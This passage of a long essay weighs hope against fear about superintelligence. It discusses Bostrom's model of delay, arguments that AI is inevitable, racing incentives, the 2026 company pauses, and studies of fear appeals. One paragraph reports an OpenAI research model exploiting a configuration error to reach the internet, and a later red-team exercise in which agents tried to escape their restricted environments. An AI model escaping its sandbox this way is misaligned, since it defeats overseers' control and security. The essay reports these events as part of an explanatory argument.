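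Bostrom's model shows which disagreements matter, though he doesn't claim to know the real risk. A critic can challenge the model without a detailed story about how AI might kill everyone. They could doubt that superintelligence would extend life so much, or that safety research would continue at the same pace during a pause. They could also argue that waiting would do less harm if ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing.

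The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's advice is more complicated. For many input values, he recommends moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. But he does conclude that people should often accept a high risk of catastrophe.

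He reaches that conclusion by counting only the interests of people alive now, and says a full judgement would have to consider much more. If future generations count too, extinction becomes far worse, because it would prevent all of them from living, while a delay of a few decades would make little difference to most of them. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, on this way of counting, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

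## Is the question moot if AI is coming anyway, or if the outcome is ours to choose?

Bostrom asks when people should launch a superintelligence, which assumes that someone can wait. Many people doubt this because companies and governments are competing to build more powerful AI, so if one stops, the others will carry on. If AI will arrive regardless, deciding whether to welcome it may seem pointless.

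Others call the question moot for nearly the opposite reason. They say that AI is neither good nor bad in itself and that its effects are ours to choose, so we should decide what those effects will be instead of hoping or fearing.

### "We already have taken the plunge"

Cowen's version of the first argument starts from two facts about American life since the Second World War. The United States has dominated much of the world, and no technology has radically changed how people live. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he argued that AI was about to bring such a change, and that the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance.

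Cowen imagined someone asking whether you would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that nobody can stay on the ground, because the old stability is ending and we will face radical uncertainty whatever we do about AI. He argued that we should therefore ask whether we will "at least get something for our trouble". He thought AI would give us a lot, including cheap intelligence, help with other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. He also wrote that "we already have taken the plunge". If America waited, China might build the technology first, and he saw no chance of an international agreement when governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization.

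When The Free Press reprinted Cowen's essay, it wrote more bluntly in its introduction that AI "cannot and will not be stopped", and that the question is therefore what people will do with it.

But other dangers don't make the dangers of AI any smaller, and even if we have to go ahead, we still have reason to check how safe AI is. Cowen also compares going ahead with doing nothing, and leaves out going ahead more slowly, which might bring most of the same benefits with less risk. And if AI's benefits are a good reason to go ahead, it matters whether AI will bring them. Cowen gives reasons to be hopeful, so he can't also think the question of hope is pointless.

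### The case from competition

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a more general case in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water eventually reaches the bottom.

Part of their evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The rest of their case is that if a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, any country that refuses it will fall behind its rivals, so somebody will always build it.

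Simultaneous inventions show that no single inventor is indispensable. Without Bell, Americans would still have had telephones, because Elisha Gray was developing one too. An AI engineer who resigns today probably won't change much either. But the claim that a whole society can't refuse a technology goes much further than this evidence, because Bell and Gray both lived in a country that rewarded people for inventing telephones.

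Drago's *Technocalvinism* compares this view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never built carts. Barnett and colleagues could answer that carts eventually reached Mexico, but Drago objects that a prediction with no time limit can never turn out wrong. His best example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised before it could compete with coal on price. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can steer a technology when good substitutes exist, but renewable energy suggests that people can sometimes create the substitute.

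*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines what a person has to believe to be sure that AI will transform society. It separates people who think this is certain from people who think it is only likely. Both groups have to assume that intelligence doesn't require a biological brain, that very long stretches of history are a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. The first group has to be certain of all three assumptions.

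People who extend historical curves have a poor record, predicting both too much growth and too little. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had noticed that coal production doubled regularly, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks most growth levels off, expected internet use to settle at about 72% of the population. In the United States it has passed 90%.

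In January 2025, when Fisher and Severini were writing, it was easier to doubt that AI would get very far than it is now that AI systems prove famous theorems. Transformative AI looks likely but not inevitable, because a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could still set the industry back by years.

### What stays open if AI is certain to arrive

Fear can be reasonable even when nobody can prevent the danger. People on a coast may know that a hurricane will arrive by morning but not whether it will destroy their homes. Similarly, even if AI is certain to arrive, its effects could be uncertain enough to leave room for both hope and fear.

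Even a guaranteed catastrophe wouldn't make it pointless to ask what to feel, because dread or grief would then be fitting.

The date is also undecided. Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology they can't prevent. In Bostrom's model, the best delay ranges from zero to more than fifteen years, so a person could believe superintelligence is inevitable and still care a great deal whether it comes in 2028 or 2040.

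The form a technology takes also depends on people's choices. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which could have run on gas. They use electric motors because the electric power industry influenced what people bought decades ago. Someone was probably always going to sell refrigerators, but they didn't have to be electric.

Barnett and colleagues think that competition will also determine what form AI takes, and that AI that replaces workers will beat AI that helps them. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. This is plausible for cleaning, where customers care mainly about the result and the price, but less so for judges or priests, because many people want a human in those jobs even if a machine would be cheaper.

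Even if AI is coming anyway, it also matters who controls it, if anyone does. Radio would have come to Germany under almost any government, but it mattered a great deal that Hitler's government was running it in 1933.

### The lazy argument

Ancient philosophers had a name for the idea that there is no point in acting if the future is already fixed. They called it the lazy argument. Cicero reports it in *de Fato* (*On Fate*), which he wrote in 44 BC, using the example of a sick person:

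1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate governs everything, but he rejected this argument. He thought that some events are fated together with the things that bring them about. If Laius is fated to be the father of Oedipus, he is also fated to sleep with his wife. Likewise, you may be fated to recover *because* you are fated to call a doctor. The first premise is therefore false for any illness that doctors can cure.

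People make the same mistake when they say that working on safety is pointless because AI will either go well or go badly. If it goes well, that may be partly because people did the work. The mistake is even clearer when they say that AI will arrive whatever people do. Just as Milo can't wrestle alone, nobody can build AI without chips, money and engineers, so the claim can't be true of everyone at once.

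Another philosopher, Carneades, thought Chrysippus should not have accepted that everything is fated. He argued that if earlier causes fix everything, then nothing is in our power, including the decision to call a doctor. Since some things clearly are in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. A patient doesn't have to settle this dispute about free will before calling a doctor, because recovery depends on that choice whether or not it is free in Carneades' sense.

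Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago compares them to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history yet wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. Barnett and colleagues can reply that AI will arrive regardless, but engineers can make it arrive sooner. This is consistent, but it means what people do still matters.

### A belief that helps to make itself true

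An engineer working on transformative AI can truthfully say, "If I don't build it, somebody else will," and so can that somebody else. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that superintelligence would be so valuable that people would do anything to build it first. Fisher and Severini add that this pressure acts on people who believe the technology is coming. They argue that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was.

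To see how this could happen, suppose two companies each decide whether to go slowly or race. The table gives the value of each result to the first company, in made-up points. The same values apply to the second company with the roles reversed.

| First company's choice | If the rival goes slowly | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 4 |

Both companies do best if both go slowly, because a safe product is worth more to them than a lead. But a company does worst if it goes slowly while its rival races. If *p* is the chance that the rival goes slowly, going slowly is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Going slowly is better only when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

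So a company should go slowly if it thinks its rival is 80% likely to do the same, and race if it puts the chance at 30%. If both companies become convinced that a race is inevitable, they will race, and each will get 4 points instead of 10.

The problem would be much harder if racing against a slow rival were worth 12 points instead of 7. Racing would then be better whatever the company believed about its rival, so trust would make no difference and the companies would need an enforceable agreement. It isn't clear which version is closer to the truth. That depends on how much the winner would gain and how much the companies fear an accident.

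### When people have held a technology back

In the 1990s the US government tried to control strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. It classified the technology as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with a back door for the authorities. Barnett and colleagues note that these efforts failed within five years, as people spread encryption software over the internet.

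AI models that anyone can download are very similar to encryption software. But training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments could find and inspect those data centres much more easily than a program on somebody's laptop. This difference will matter less as training gets cheaper.

Restraint has worked better with human cloning. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many governments banned cloning people, and no one is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues accept that this appears to be a real counterexample, but point out that a country would wait decades to gain any advantage from its clones. AI can bring in money within months, so cloning is weak evidence that governments could hold back AI.

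Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing can replace them. Several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today only nine do. So governments have limited the spread of even a decisive weapon, partly through treaties and partly by promising to defend allies that didn't build it. Limiting the number of builders would help less with superintelligence, since a single careless one might cause a catastrophe.

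### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run remained on hold afterwards. OpenAI said it did this because of the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

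Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither company was stopping, and that Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, competition doesn't always push companies to go faster, because they also compete for staff, some of whom are worried.

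In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, its second pause in development in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

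Anthropic slowed down too, delaying pretraining (the first stage of building a model) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

These delays are strong evidence that companies can slow down at least briefly despite competition. No law forced either company to wait, and they were each other's main rivals at the time. The delays are much weaker evidence that companies would hold back for years. They lasted weeks, OpenAI's came after things had already gone wrong, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume.

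### Proposals for agreed limits

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on longer-lasting limits to how intelligent superintelligence gets, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They would let the limits rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable.

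The limits have to be defined by some measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The first company in the table has the same problem, because it doesn't know *p*. OpenAI decided to publish its own perplexity figures despite their commercial value, and doing so could help if other companies did the same.

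OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable would have to predict that OpenAI will break this promise or that somebody else will build it anyway. Either could easily happen. The proposal has no agreed thresholds and nobody to enforce them, and a company that is ahead may also have commercial reasons to want limits on everyone.

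Governments have also begun to talk. When Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said, according to Voice of America, that the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Cowen was therefore too pessimistic in 2023 when he said that no form of international cooperation was on the table. He may still be right that the two countries won't accept binding limits, and an unwritten promise is weak evidence that they will.

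### Neither good nor bad, nor neutral

If people can influence how AI turns out, it becomes more tempting to make the opposite argument, that the question is moot because we can choose the outcome. A hammer can drive a nail or injure someone, and nobody asks whether to be hopeful about hammers. Perhaps AI is also just a tool, and we should decide to use it well.

People who say this sometimes quote only half of the historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law. The full law, in *Technology and History* (Kranzberg, 1986), is "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that technologies often have effects far beyond their purpose, and that the same technology can have very different results in different places.

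Kranzberg's main example is the insecticide DDT. Western countries banned it because it was poisoning birds and fish, and they could afford other ways to control pests. India kept using it. According to World Health Organization figures he cites, DDT cut malaria in India from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 a year to 1,500. So DDT was neither good nor bad in itself, but a country's decision to use or ban it had serious consequences for people and wildlife.

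In *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018), the historian Eric Schatzberg reads the law as more than a warning about side effects. He argues that technology is a form of human action as well as a collection of objects, and that human action always involves values. A hammer in a drawer may be neutral, but a company that trains an AI model decides what to reward and what to forbid, so it has made some of the important choices before anyone else decides how to use the model.

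Kranzberg makes a similar point in reply to fellow historian Lynn White, who wrote that a new device "merely opens a door" and doesn't force anyone through it. Kranzberg says that an open door is an invitation. He also asks who decides which doors to open, whether the corridor behind the door determines where people go next, and whether they can turn back. He admits that historians don't know how far technology shapes society, but his questions still show that "it depends on our choices" is a very incomplete answer.

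### Who gets to choose?

The outcome of an election is entirely up to the voters, but it still makes sense for a voter to hope or fear. She controls one vote, and the result depends on millions of others that she can't control and can only partly predict.

AI is in "our" hands in the same sense. No person or government decides how it turns out. Altman runs one of the world's most powerful AI companies, but he still has to guess what his rivals are doing. An American president can regulate American companies but not Chinese ones. Palmer may be right that the harm from AI will come from how people choose to introduce it, but most people who live with the results will have had very little say in those choices.

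The argument from choice is right about things that are completely under a person's control. If you can raise your arm whenever you like, it would be odd to hope that you will raise it, because you can just decide to. But hardly anyone has that much control over AI. Even if all of humanity could agree on a plan, the plan might fail, just as a patient can choose an operation but not whether it works.

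Having little control is still very different from having none. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that a new safety rule would reduce its probability from 10% to 9.9%, a cut of 0.1 percentage points. The number of lives saved in expectation is

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000.

The rule has a one in a thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone. If 10,000 people worked to get it adopted and shared the credit equally, each would have saved 800 lives in expectation, meaning on average if the same situation could happen many times.

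Nobody can measure a change of 0.1 percentage points in a probability that is itself a guess, and a badly designed rule that raised the risk by that much would cause 8 million expected deaths. The example is therefore no guide to which rules to support. It does show that a person could believe AI is certain to arrive, have only a tiny influence over what happens next, and still have a great deal to gain by using that influence. The 10,000 people would also have nearly as much to fear as before, because the remaining risk would be 9.9%.

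## Does it matter what we feel, if only actions count?

Some people reject the question of whether to be hopeful or fearful about AI. They argue that how AI turns out depends on which laws governments pass, how carefully engineers test their systems and how much safety research gets done. A minister who signs a good law does the same good whether she feels hope, fear or nothing at all. So, they conclude, we should debate what to do instead of how to feel.

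A minister's mood may affect whether she reads a bill, whom she believes and whether she is willing to annoy the companies that oppose it, even though it adds nothing to the law once she has signed. So even if only actions count, feelings matter if they change what people do, and psychologists can test whether they do.

### Soares's grim-o-meter

Nate Soares makes a better case for setting feelings aside. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. In his essay *Detach the grim-o-meter* (2015), he says many people seem to have an internal gauge of how grim things are, and think they should keep it accurate. A student hears that he may fail a class, gets grimmer and works harder. Then he hears about an earthquake abroad, gets grimmer again, and perhaps feels guilty when the grimness wears off too soon.

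Soares thinks people should stop basing how grim they feel on the state of the world. Grimness has only about seven levels, maybe twelve, which is too few to reflect the enormous suffering in a world of billions of people. If it matched the state of the world, it would stay at the maximum until humanity was safe. If people rescaled it to respond to ordinary good and bad news, their mood would swing with events that have little to do with their lives, such as a fall in demand in China. He recommends getting grim when the work in front of you is hard and relaxing when you can. You can still draw resolve from how bad things are, and then enjoy a picnic.

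This is good advice for someone who expects to work on AI risk for years. But it doesn't support the claim that feelings don't matter, because Soares wants people to manage their moods in order to work better. His advice also addresses only which feelings are prudent, not which are fitting.

One drawback of the advice is that people who get grim only about the task in front of them may never notice that it's the wrong task. An engineer with pleasant colleagues and interesting problems might go for years without feeling grim about what her company is building. Nielsen, who worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, did stop and think because he was worried about the world. He describes the conflict as sometimes gut-wrenching. He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book on neural networks offline, then decided that these would be reflexes and that he should investigate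 the danger properly first. Soares could answer that Nielsen needed only the belief that AI was dangerous, not the misery. Perhaps, but plenty of people hold alarming beliefs about AI without ever reconsidering their careers.

### What frightening messages do

Most research on how fear affects behavior comes from health campaigns. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students lectures on tooth decay, and the most frightening lecture changed the students' habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions Janis and Feshbach identified: people stopped paying attention, turned against the speaker, or avoided and forgot the message. Many health campaigners still believe that fear backfires.

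*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of the evidence, doesn't support them. It combined 248 samples with 27,372 people and compared groups that received more and less frightening messages. The more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of a group of 100 past about eleven others. The review found no circumstances in which such messages reliably made things worse. But in the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages worked only about as well as moderately frightening ones.

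The average effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that the recommended action would work or that they could manage it, and 0.21 when it didn't. The communication researcher Kim Witte had proposed an explanation for this in 1992, which she called the extended parallel process model. It has two steps:

1. A person who hears a warning judges how serious the danger is and whether it could affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore it.
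2. If it frightens them, they judge whether anything would protect them and whether they could do it. If so, they try to control the danger. If not, they try to control their fear, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the people who warn about it.

A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung and hears about a free course may sign up for it, but one who has already failed to quit six times may change the channel. In a study by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, threatening anti-smoking messages had no effect when they contained little information about how to quit, and an effect size of 0.81 when they contained a lot.

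The review supports what the model says about action better than what it says about avoidance. Messages that offered no remedy still helped a little on average, when they should have backfired if frightened people usually turned away on seeing no remedy. The messages with and without assurances also mostly came from different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

These studies tested the effects of messages, and only 71 of the 248 samples measured how frightened people became, so some messages may have worked by informing people rather than frightening them. It is also easier to change what people say than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

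AI is a hard case for this kind of message, because a frightened nurse can't protect herself from AI as effectively as a frightened smoker can by quitting. Frightening messages also worked about twice as well when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, as when they recommended a lasting change, and political pressure on AI companies would have to last for years. If Witte is right, the people most likely to avoid the subject are those who think AI might kill everyone and see nothing anyone could do about it. Telling them that AI is inevitable would make them more likely to avoid the subject.

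### Hope that helps and hope that lulls

Hope can motivate people or make them complacent. Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer (2002) asked German students about to look for work how likely they were to find it, and how often they daydreamed about succeeding. Two years later, the students with high expectations had received more job offers and earned more. Daydreaming lets people enjoy a job in their imagination without applying for it, and the students who did it often had sent out fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less.

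Research on climate change shows a similar split. Maria Ojala (2012) found that young Swedes whose hope rested on what they and others could do tended to behave in more environmentally friendly ways, while those whose hope rested on playing down the problem tended to do so less. These are correlations, but Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) ran an experiment in which they gave people an optimistic or a pessimistic message about progress in cutting carbon emissions. The optimistic message made people feel less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to reduce emissions.

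Vivid descriptions of the future may not help much either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised letters with 1,654 people, describing life after society had acted on climate change or failed to. People who felt better about the future in which society acted supported climate policies more, but the letters didn't increase support.

So the content of the hope seems to matter a lot. Someone who hopes that AI will cure cancer, and imagines the cures arriving by themselves, has no reason to do anything. But if they hope that researchers will learn to detect deceptive AI systems, and know that the researchers need money, they have a reason to donate.

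### Experiments with messages about AI

Warnings about AI can change minds quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried, so the public might react differently.

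A frightening text can also weaken people's confidence in the remedy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that safety testing works. The study only compared their views before and after reading. Still, if Witte is right, this combination is bad for anyone who wants readers to support safety testing.

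Critics such as Lennard complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which worried every group more than extinction did. One experiment gave weak evidence that people who read the existential headlines took the impact of present harms less seriously, but the next, larger experiment found no such effect.

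This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. It doesn't show whether newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time, can do the same. A committee that spends a year on superintelligence may well do less about biased hiring software.

People who fear AI also tend to support regulating it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in seven countries who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want it regulated. This is another correlation, but experiments suggest that messages can change people's opinions. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that Americans supported AI more when it was described to them as a source of social progress than when it was described as a Pandora's box.

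The most direct comparison of hope and fear comes from an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation. Three groups read an article about catastrophic risk from AI. One version covered only the dangers, another stressed promising work on preventing them, and a third moved from the dangers to that work. The frightening version raised people's estimates of the risk the most, and 9% of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of a control group. It also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause. But all three versions increased support for a federal regulator by similar amounts. The hopeful one did at least as well as the others, apparently because its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work. The result on regulation fits Witte's model, but the study used only one article of each kind and tested many hypotheses,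 so some of its results may be due to chance.

People can want a rule for everyone without changing what they do themselves. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, told parents of teenagers that AI helps with writing. They also told some of these parents that students with access to AI had later scored nearly 20% lower on a maths test without it. This warning raised from 44% to 57% the share of parents who would prefer that no student use AI. Yet parents who had read it offered just as much for an AI subscription for their own child. Their offers rose by more than 60% when the share of other teenagers using AI rose from 20% to 80%.

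A stronger warning reduced what parents offered, but they still offered more when more of their children's peers used AI. The parents feared both that AI would harm their child's mind and that their child would fall behind. Each parent could act on the second fear individually, but protecting a child from the first without putting that child at a disadvantage would take a rule for everyone. AI companies that race because they expect their rivals to race are in much the same position.

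Fear of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which were most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. Trippenbach's team, which works for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, suggests that people push away reminders of death. However, Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from that theory and found no support for them. People may just find it easier to picture losing a job than the end of the world. The ranking is also only relative, so even the weakest message might have moved some people to act.

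Anger may matter more than either hope or fear. In two large online experiments in the United States, economists used videos to provoke positive or negative feelings. Anger influenced people's policy views much more than fear did, and positive feelings had little effect.

### Jonas's case for fear

If feelings affect conduct, people might choose which ones to encourage. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued for fear in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought technology had given people the power to end humanity, and that traditional ethics did not address power on that scale.

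Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear". He argued that people should deliberately imagine distant disasters and let themselves be afraid, because we often discover what we value only when something threatens it. He also argued that they should give a forecast of doom more weight than a forecast of bliss when everything is at stake. People may gamble with their own money, and sometimes with other people's, but in his view nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence to make life better.

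A person could follow both Jonas's advice and Soares's, by taking Jonas's when deciding whether to build something and Soares's on an ordinary working day. The two look like opposites because Jonas wants people to work up a fear about the state of the world.

The best-known objection to rules like Jonas's is that they forbid everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes it against strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Suppose that launching a superintelligence now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that waiting twenty years has a 1% chance of leaving everyone to die from an engineered disease that the superintelligence could have stopped. A rule against ever risking humanity's existence forbids both launching and waiting. People who think the rule favours waiting have considered only the danger of launching.

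Jonas has a partial answer, because he accepted that a leader might have to risk everything to prevent an even worse disaster. That suggests comparing the two risks and choosing the smaller, which here means waiting. But the comparison requires probabilities, and Jonas wanted a rule for cases where nobody can forecast well. If the chance of the deadly disease were 12%, his rule would mean launching.

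Jonas's claim about values survives the objection. He holds that no amount of wealth or health could justify a serious risk of extinction when nothing forces us to take it. He would therefore reject Bostrom's calculation, in which longer lives can justify a very large risk, though someone dying of cancer might side with Bostrom. A person could also follow Jonas's rule calmly. Fear is useful mainly because it makes people notice the danger, and it can't help them judge which of two dangers is greater.

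### Danaher and Nielsen on optimism

The philosopher John Danaher defends a limited kind of optimism in *Techno-optimism* (2022). He defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He thinks the strong forms are indefensible, partly because people get used to each improvement and soon want the next one, and partly because technology can't solve problems without good institutions. But he thinks a modest version may be defensible, in which people can make technology go well if they work together.

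This kind of hope seems to motivate people because the good outcome depends on their efforts. But it may be too modest to count as optimism. "AI will go well if people make it go well" is nearly a truism, and a pessimist who thinks people won't bother can accept it. To be an optimist in the ordinary sense, Danaher also needs a reason to think people will probably make the effort.

Nielsen calls his version wise optimism. He asks how people can get the most from science and technology while "supplying safety sufficient to ensure a healthy, flourishing civilization". A foolish optimist counts on the benefits and assumes that safety will come without anyone having to supply it.

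Nielsen doesn't think people can solve the problem by developing only harmless technologies. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Von Neumann thought safety could come only from a long series of small, correct decisions, made with "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

Nielsen also thinks it would be foolish to feel safe just because AI systems obey their users. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and an obedient superintelligence would have helped it greatly. Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power that a superintelligence gives to whoever controls it, or to itself. Even technologies meant to protect people from AI, such as devices that connect brains to computers, could create new dangers. So someone who is optimistic only because alignment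 research is going well is overlooking much of the problem.

A pessimist could do the same safety work as a wise optimist. The practical case for optimism is that more people will start the work, and keep at it, if they think it can succeed. Research on frightening messages gives this some support, since people respond better to such messages when they believe the remedy works.

### When a useful feeling is unfounded

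An unfounded fear can do good, just as a fitting fear can be bad for the person who feels it. A hospital manager might wrongly believe that AI hackers will target her hospital next. She buys backup servers, and they save the patients' records when the basement floods. So experiments on the effects of frightening messages can't show whether fear of AI is fitting.

However, a feeling can change the facts it is about. If hope leads thousands of capable people to work on safety, a good outcome may become more likely, and optimism would then be better supported. If anxious engineers sleep badly and misread their test results, an accident may become more likely. Feelings can have these effects only to the extent that people's work affects the outcome, and hope cannot make a safety method work if the method is based on a mistake.

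### May leaders stir up hope or fear?

In March 1933 Americans were so afraid of losing their savings that they were rushing to withdraw them, which was making banks fail. President Franklin Roosevelt closed all the banks, had officials check which were sound, and explained on the radio that the ones that reopened would be safe. Within two weeks people had returned more than half of the cash they had been hoarding.

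Roosevelt set out to calm people, and it's hard to object, because he told them why they could be confident and had done something to justify that confidence. It would have been very different if he had reopened the banks without checking them, even if the same speech had worked just as well. Leaders treat people as able to judge for themselves when they give them evidence and let them feel whatever it supports. Choosing the feeling first, whether hope or fear, and then looking for stories to produce it is manipulation.

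By this test, an AI executive who privately puts the risk of extinction at 10% may describe diseases that AI could cure, but shouldn't leave out that risk. Campaigners may describe the risk as long as they don't present a guess as a measurement.

Harder cases arise when leaders say only true things. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children partly to create demand for policies that would also reduce larger risks. They think stories of real harm, such as a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, can raise AI's political importance "regardless of how common they may be". Parents have good reason to care about such stories. But people judge how common something is by how easily they can remember an example, so a campaigner who relies on one terrible case without saying how rare it is may leave parents thinking such cases are more common than they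 are. The campaign could also fail to reduce the larger risks, because a law that keeps children away from chatbots may do nothing about superintelligence.

Jonas went further and wondered whether politics might eventually have to resort to something like Plato's "noble lie", with leaders acting on fear while offering the public hope. Deceiving people in an emergency might sometimes save them, as when a theatre manager clears a burning building by announcing a fault with the lights. But the manager knows about the fire and needs to fool the audience for only a few minutes. Leaders who lied about AI would have to keep lying for years without being sure they were right, and the lie would stop the public from correcting them. If people found out, they might ignore the next warning, even if it was true.

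Leaders also can't control how people act on their fears. A senator who describes the dangers of superintelligence to build support for slowing down might instead convince her voters that America must get such a powerful technology before China does.
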